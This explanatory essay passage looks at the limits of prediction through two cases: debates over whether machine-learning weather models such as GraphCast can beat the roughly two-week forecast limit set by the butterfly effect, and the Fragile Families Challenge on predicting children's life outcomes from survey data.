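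Suppose a forecast is useful for 10 days today and the first halving of the starting error adds 1.5 days. Under ordinary chaos, every further halving also adds 1.5 days. Under the butterfly effect, suppose that each one adds half as much as the last:

| Starting error | Useful forecast, ordinary chaos | Useful forecast, butterfly effect |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10 days | 10 days |
| 1/2 | 11.5 days | 11.5 days |
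| 1/8 | 14.5 days | 12.6 days |
| 1/1,024 | 25 days | 13.0 days |

In the last column, no improvement in the measurements can extend the forecast past 13 days. Physics-based simulations of the real atmosphere behave roughly like this. Vonich and Hakim cite studies that put the limit at 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

#### Starting conditions chosen with hindsight

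Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. Their procedure was:

1. Start GraphCast from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations, and forecast two days ahead.
2. Compare the forecast with what ERA5 shows for those days, and calculate how to change the starting conditions to reduce the error.
3. Make the changes, repeat up to 100 times, then extend the forecast by three days and continue.

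Across 732 starting times in 2020, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average after ten days than ordinary GraphCast forecasts, and every case improved by at least 77%. For 61 of the starting times, the procedure was extended to 32 days using more precise arithmetic. Forecasters usually call a forecast useful while its predicted departures from normal weather have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones. The adjusted forecasts met this standard for 27.5 days and kept a statistically significant advantage over the ordinary ones up to day 33.

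This procedure can't be used to forecast the weather, because finding the starting conditions requires data on the following month's weather. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting conditions exist. Earlier studies also defined the limit differently, as the point when two nearly identical starting states become unrelated. Vonich and Hakim looked for the point when adjusting the starting state stops reducing the error.

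The adjustments may correct GraphCast's own faults instead of errors in the starting conditions. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather. The adjustments lowered GraphCast's error at day four by 62%, but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Vonich and Hakim acknowledged that the adjustments corrected both the starting conditions and GraphCast's faults. They also argued that the procedure hadn't just found a trick that fools the network, because the average adjustment formed a coherent pattern, a stronger air circulation in the tropics. The procedure worked as well in 12 cases with a different reconstruction of past weather, on which GraphCast hadn't trained.

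#### Models without the butterfly effect

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, object that machine-learning models can't settle this question. They ran six such models and a physics-based one, ICON, from starting states that differed by only 0.1% of today's uncertainty. In ICON, the differences grew very fast around storms and heavy rain and then spread. When they varied the size of the differences, ICON's forecasts reached a limit of 12 to 13 days by their measure.

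None of the machine-learning models behaved this way consistently. In some, including Pangu-Weather, small errors grew no faster than large ones, which would make the atmosphere predictable for any length of time. Others, including GraphCast, showed fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise. In two models the noise disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on a different type of processor.

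A long forecast from a model doesn't refute the limit if the model lacks the process that is supposed to impose it. Vonich and Hakim answered that they had compared GraphCast with the real atmosphere, not with another run of GraphCast. They argued that if fast small-scale errors controlled the large-scale weather, no starting state should produce a forecast that matches a month of it. They suggested that small-scale errors may affect the larger scales only weakly.

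In August 2026, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* weakened part of that answer. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues trained models on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, whose true behaviour they could calculate. A model that saw only the slow variables, and only at long intervals, forecast them well, but its errors grew at about an eighth of the true rate. Slow error growth in a machine-learning model is therefore poor evidence that errors grow slowly in the real system.

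Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both the missing butterfly effect and the accuracy of these models to training data that leaves out small, fast processes, so the models learn the average effect of these processes without the errors they produce. Pangu-Weather has versions that forecast in steps of 24 hours or one hour. The 24-hour version was useful for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect, while the one-hour version had something like it and was useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step length on the butterfly effect, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and also generated unrealistic small-scale detail. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn that disagreement with a physics-based model doesn't by itself show that a machine-learning model is wrong.

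#### The latest exchange

In November 2026 Vonich and Hakim published a test that weakened their own case. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, they kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast instead, separately for each of 36 starting dates. The improvement was almost the same:

| What they adjusted | Reduction in GraphCast's error over ten days |
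|---|---|
| Starting conditions | 79% |
| The model | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| The model, with a separate correction for each day | 87% |

A small adjustment, described by 1,536 numbers in a model with 36.7 million parameters, lowered the error at day ten by 71% but made the forecast for the first six hours slightly worse. In a chaotic model, a small change at the start can have a large effect ten days later, so there are many ways to steer a forecast towards a known outcome. A good fit doesn't show which adjustment corrects a real error.

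Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. When it did not, they adjusted GraphCast instead. The adjusted starting conditions alone lowered GraphCast's error by 31%, down from 79%, and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, up from 14%. More than half of the original gain therefore seems to have been specific to GraphCast. Even the rest may not be a real correction, because the two models could share faults. They write that the success of the day-by-day corrections "raises uncertainty about our earlier interpretation" of the 30-day result.

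The two-week limit has been challenged but not passed. Machine learning has produced a new model and a new way to define the limit, but neither has yet shown that the atmosphere is predictable for a month. The evidence for the limit also comes from models, so it isn't conclusive either. Selz and Craig started all their runs from a single date, and the most detailed version of ICON needed too much computing to include in the test that produced the figure of 12 to 13 days.

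### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 tested how well people could predict a teenager's life from survey data. The data came from a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families since a child's birth around 2000, with interviews then and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. Competitors used the data up to age 9 to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, perseverance and material hardship in the household. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts 160 submitted models, from conventional statistics to machine learning, and reports that all of them predicted poorly. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who organised the challenge, reported in 2020 that the best models barely beat a simple baseline that used only a few predictors.

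The scores were R² values on families that the competitors hadn't seen. R² is 0 for a model that predicts the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect model. The best score for grades was 0.19, so the squared error was 81% of what predicting the average would give. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, so the typical error was only 10% smaller than it would be from predicting the average grade for every child.

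These scores could reflect a real limit, or just too little data. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, suggests that lives may be inherently unpredictable over the six years between the last survey and the outcome. To separate the possibilities, let m be the average outcome of all children who have exactly the same survey answers. For a model that predicts f and a child whose real outcome is Y, the average squared error splits into two parts:

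average of (Y − f)² = average of (Y − m)² + average of (m − f)².

The first part is irreducible given the survey. For example, two children with identical answers at age 9 will have different grades at 15 if one of them loses a parent at 13. The second part is learning error, which a better model or more families could remove.

Repeated labels, which can reveal this split for photographs or chemicals, don't work here because no two families give the same thousands of answers and a childhood can't be repeated. So for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Ian Lundberg and colleagues, a team of 16 researchers, held 114 interviews with 73 people from 40 of the families. They used the results of the challenge to choose the families, because children whose outcomes the algorithm had predicted badly could be especially informative about why prediction fails.

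From the interviews and the split of the error, the researchers concluded that many life outcomes should be expected to be unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large datasets. The interviews are a way to audit failures by asking the people concerned instead of checking an answer key. They can reveal causes that the survey missed, such as events after age 9 or factors that no question covered. Their weakness is hindsight, because people who know how a child fared can usually explain it, even if the same circumstances led to different results for other children. Forty families are also too few to show how much of the remaining 81% is irreducible.

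No one is known to have beaten the best scores in the challenge by a large margin. A Danish team has since trained a model on national records of health, work and income, and it predicted early deaths better than existing methods. But death is a different outcome and the records are much more detailed, so this doesn't show that better predictions were possible with the challenge's data.

### The evidence behind the limits

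The human error rates on ImageNet and Switchboard measured how well particular people did under particular conditions. They were no reason to expect models to stop improving at that level, and there were signs from the start that error could go lower. GoogLeNet correctly classified most of the images the human annotator got wrong, and IBM's transcribers made fewer errors than Microsoft's.

The evidence from the Fragile Families Challenge is better because it measures how well models predict, not how well people do, and because there is a plausible reason for the error, since much can happen to a child in six years. It also includes many attempts with different methods, scored on families the competitors hadn't seen. But all 160 models learned from the same few thousand families, so a shortage of data would have held them all back in the same way. Their agreement can't rule that out, just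 as a plateau on a benchmark can't.

Researchers have also made much less effort to beat this limit. The challenge lasted five months, while the ImageNet contest ran for years and attracted large companies, so the limit's survival is weak evidence that it is real. The results support the claim that nobody has predicted these six outcomes well from this survey. To support the claim that such outcomes are unpredictable, researchers would have to ask the same questions of many more families and find that the error does not fall. Asking the questions again when the children are 14 would show how much of the error comes from the six-year gap.
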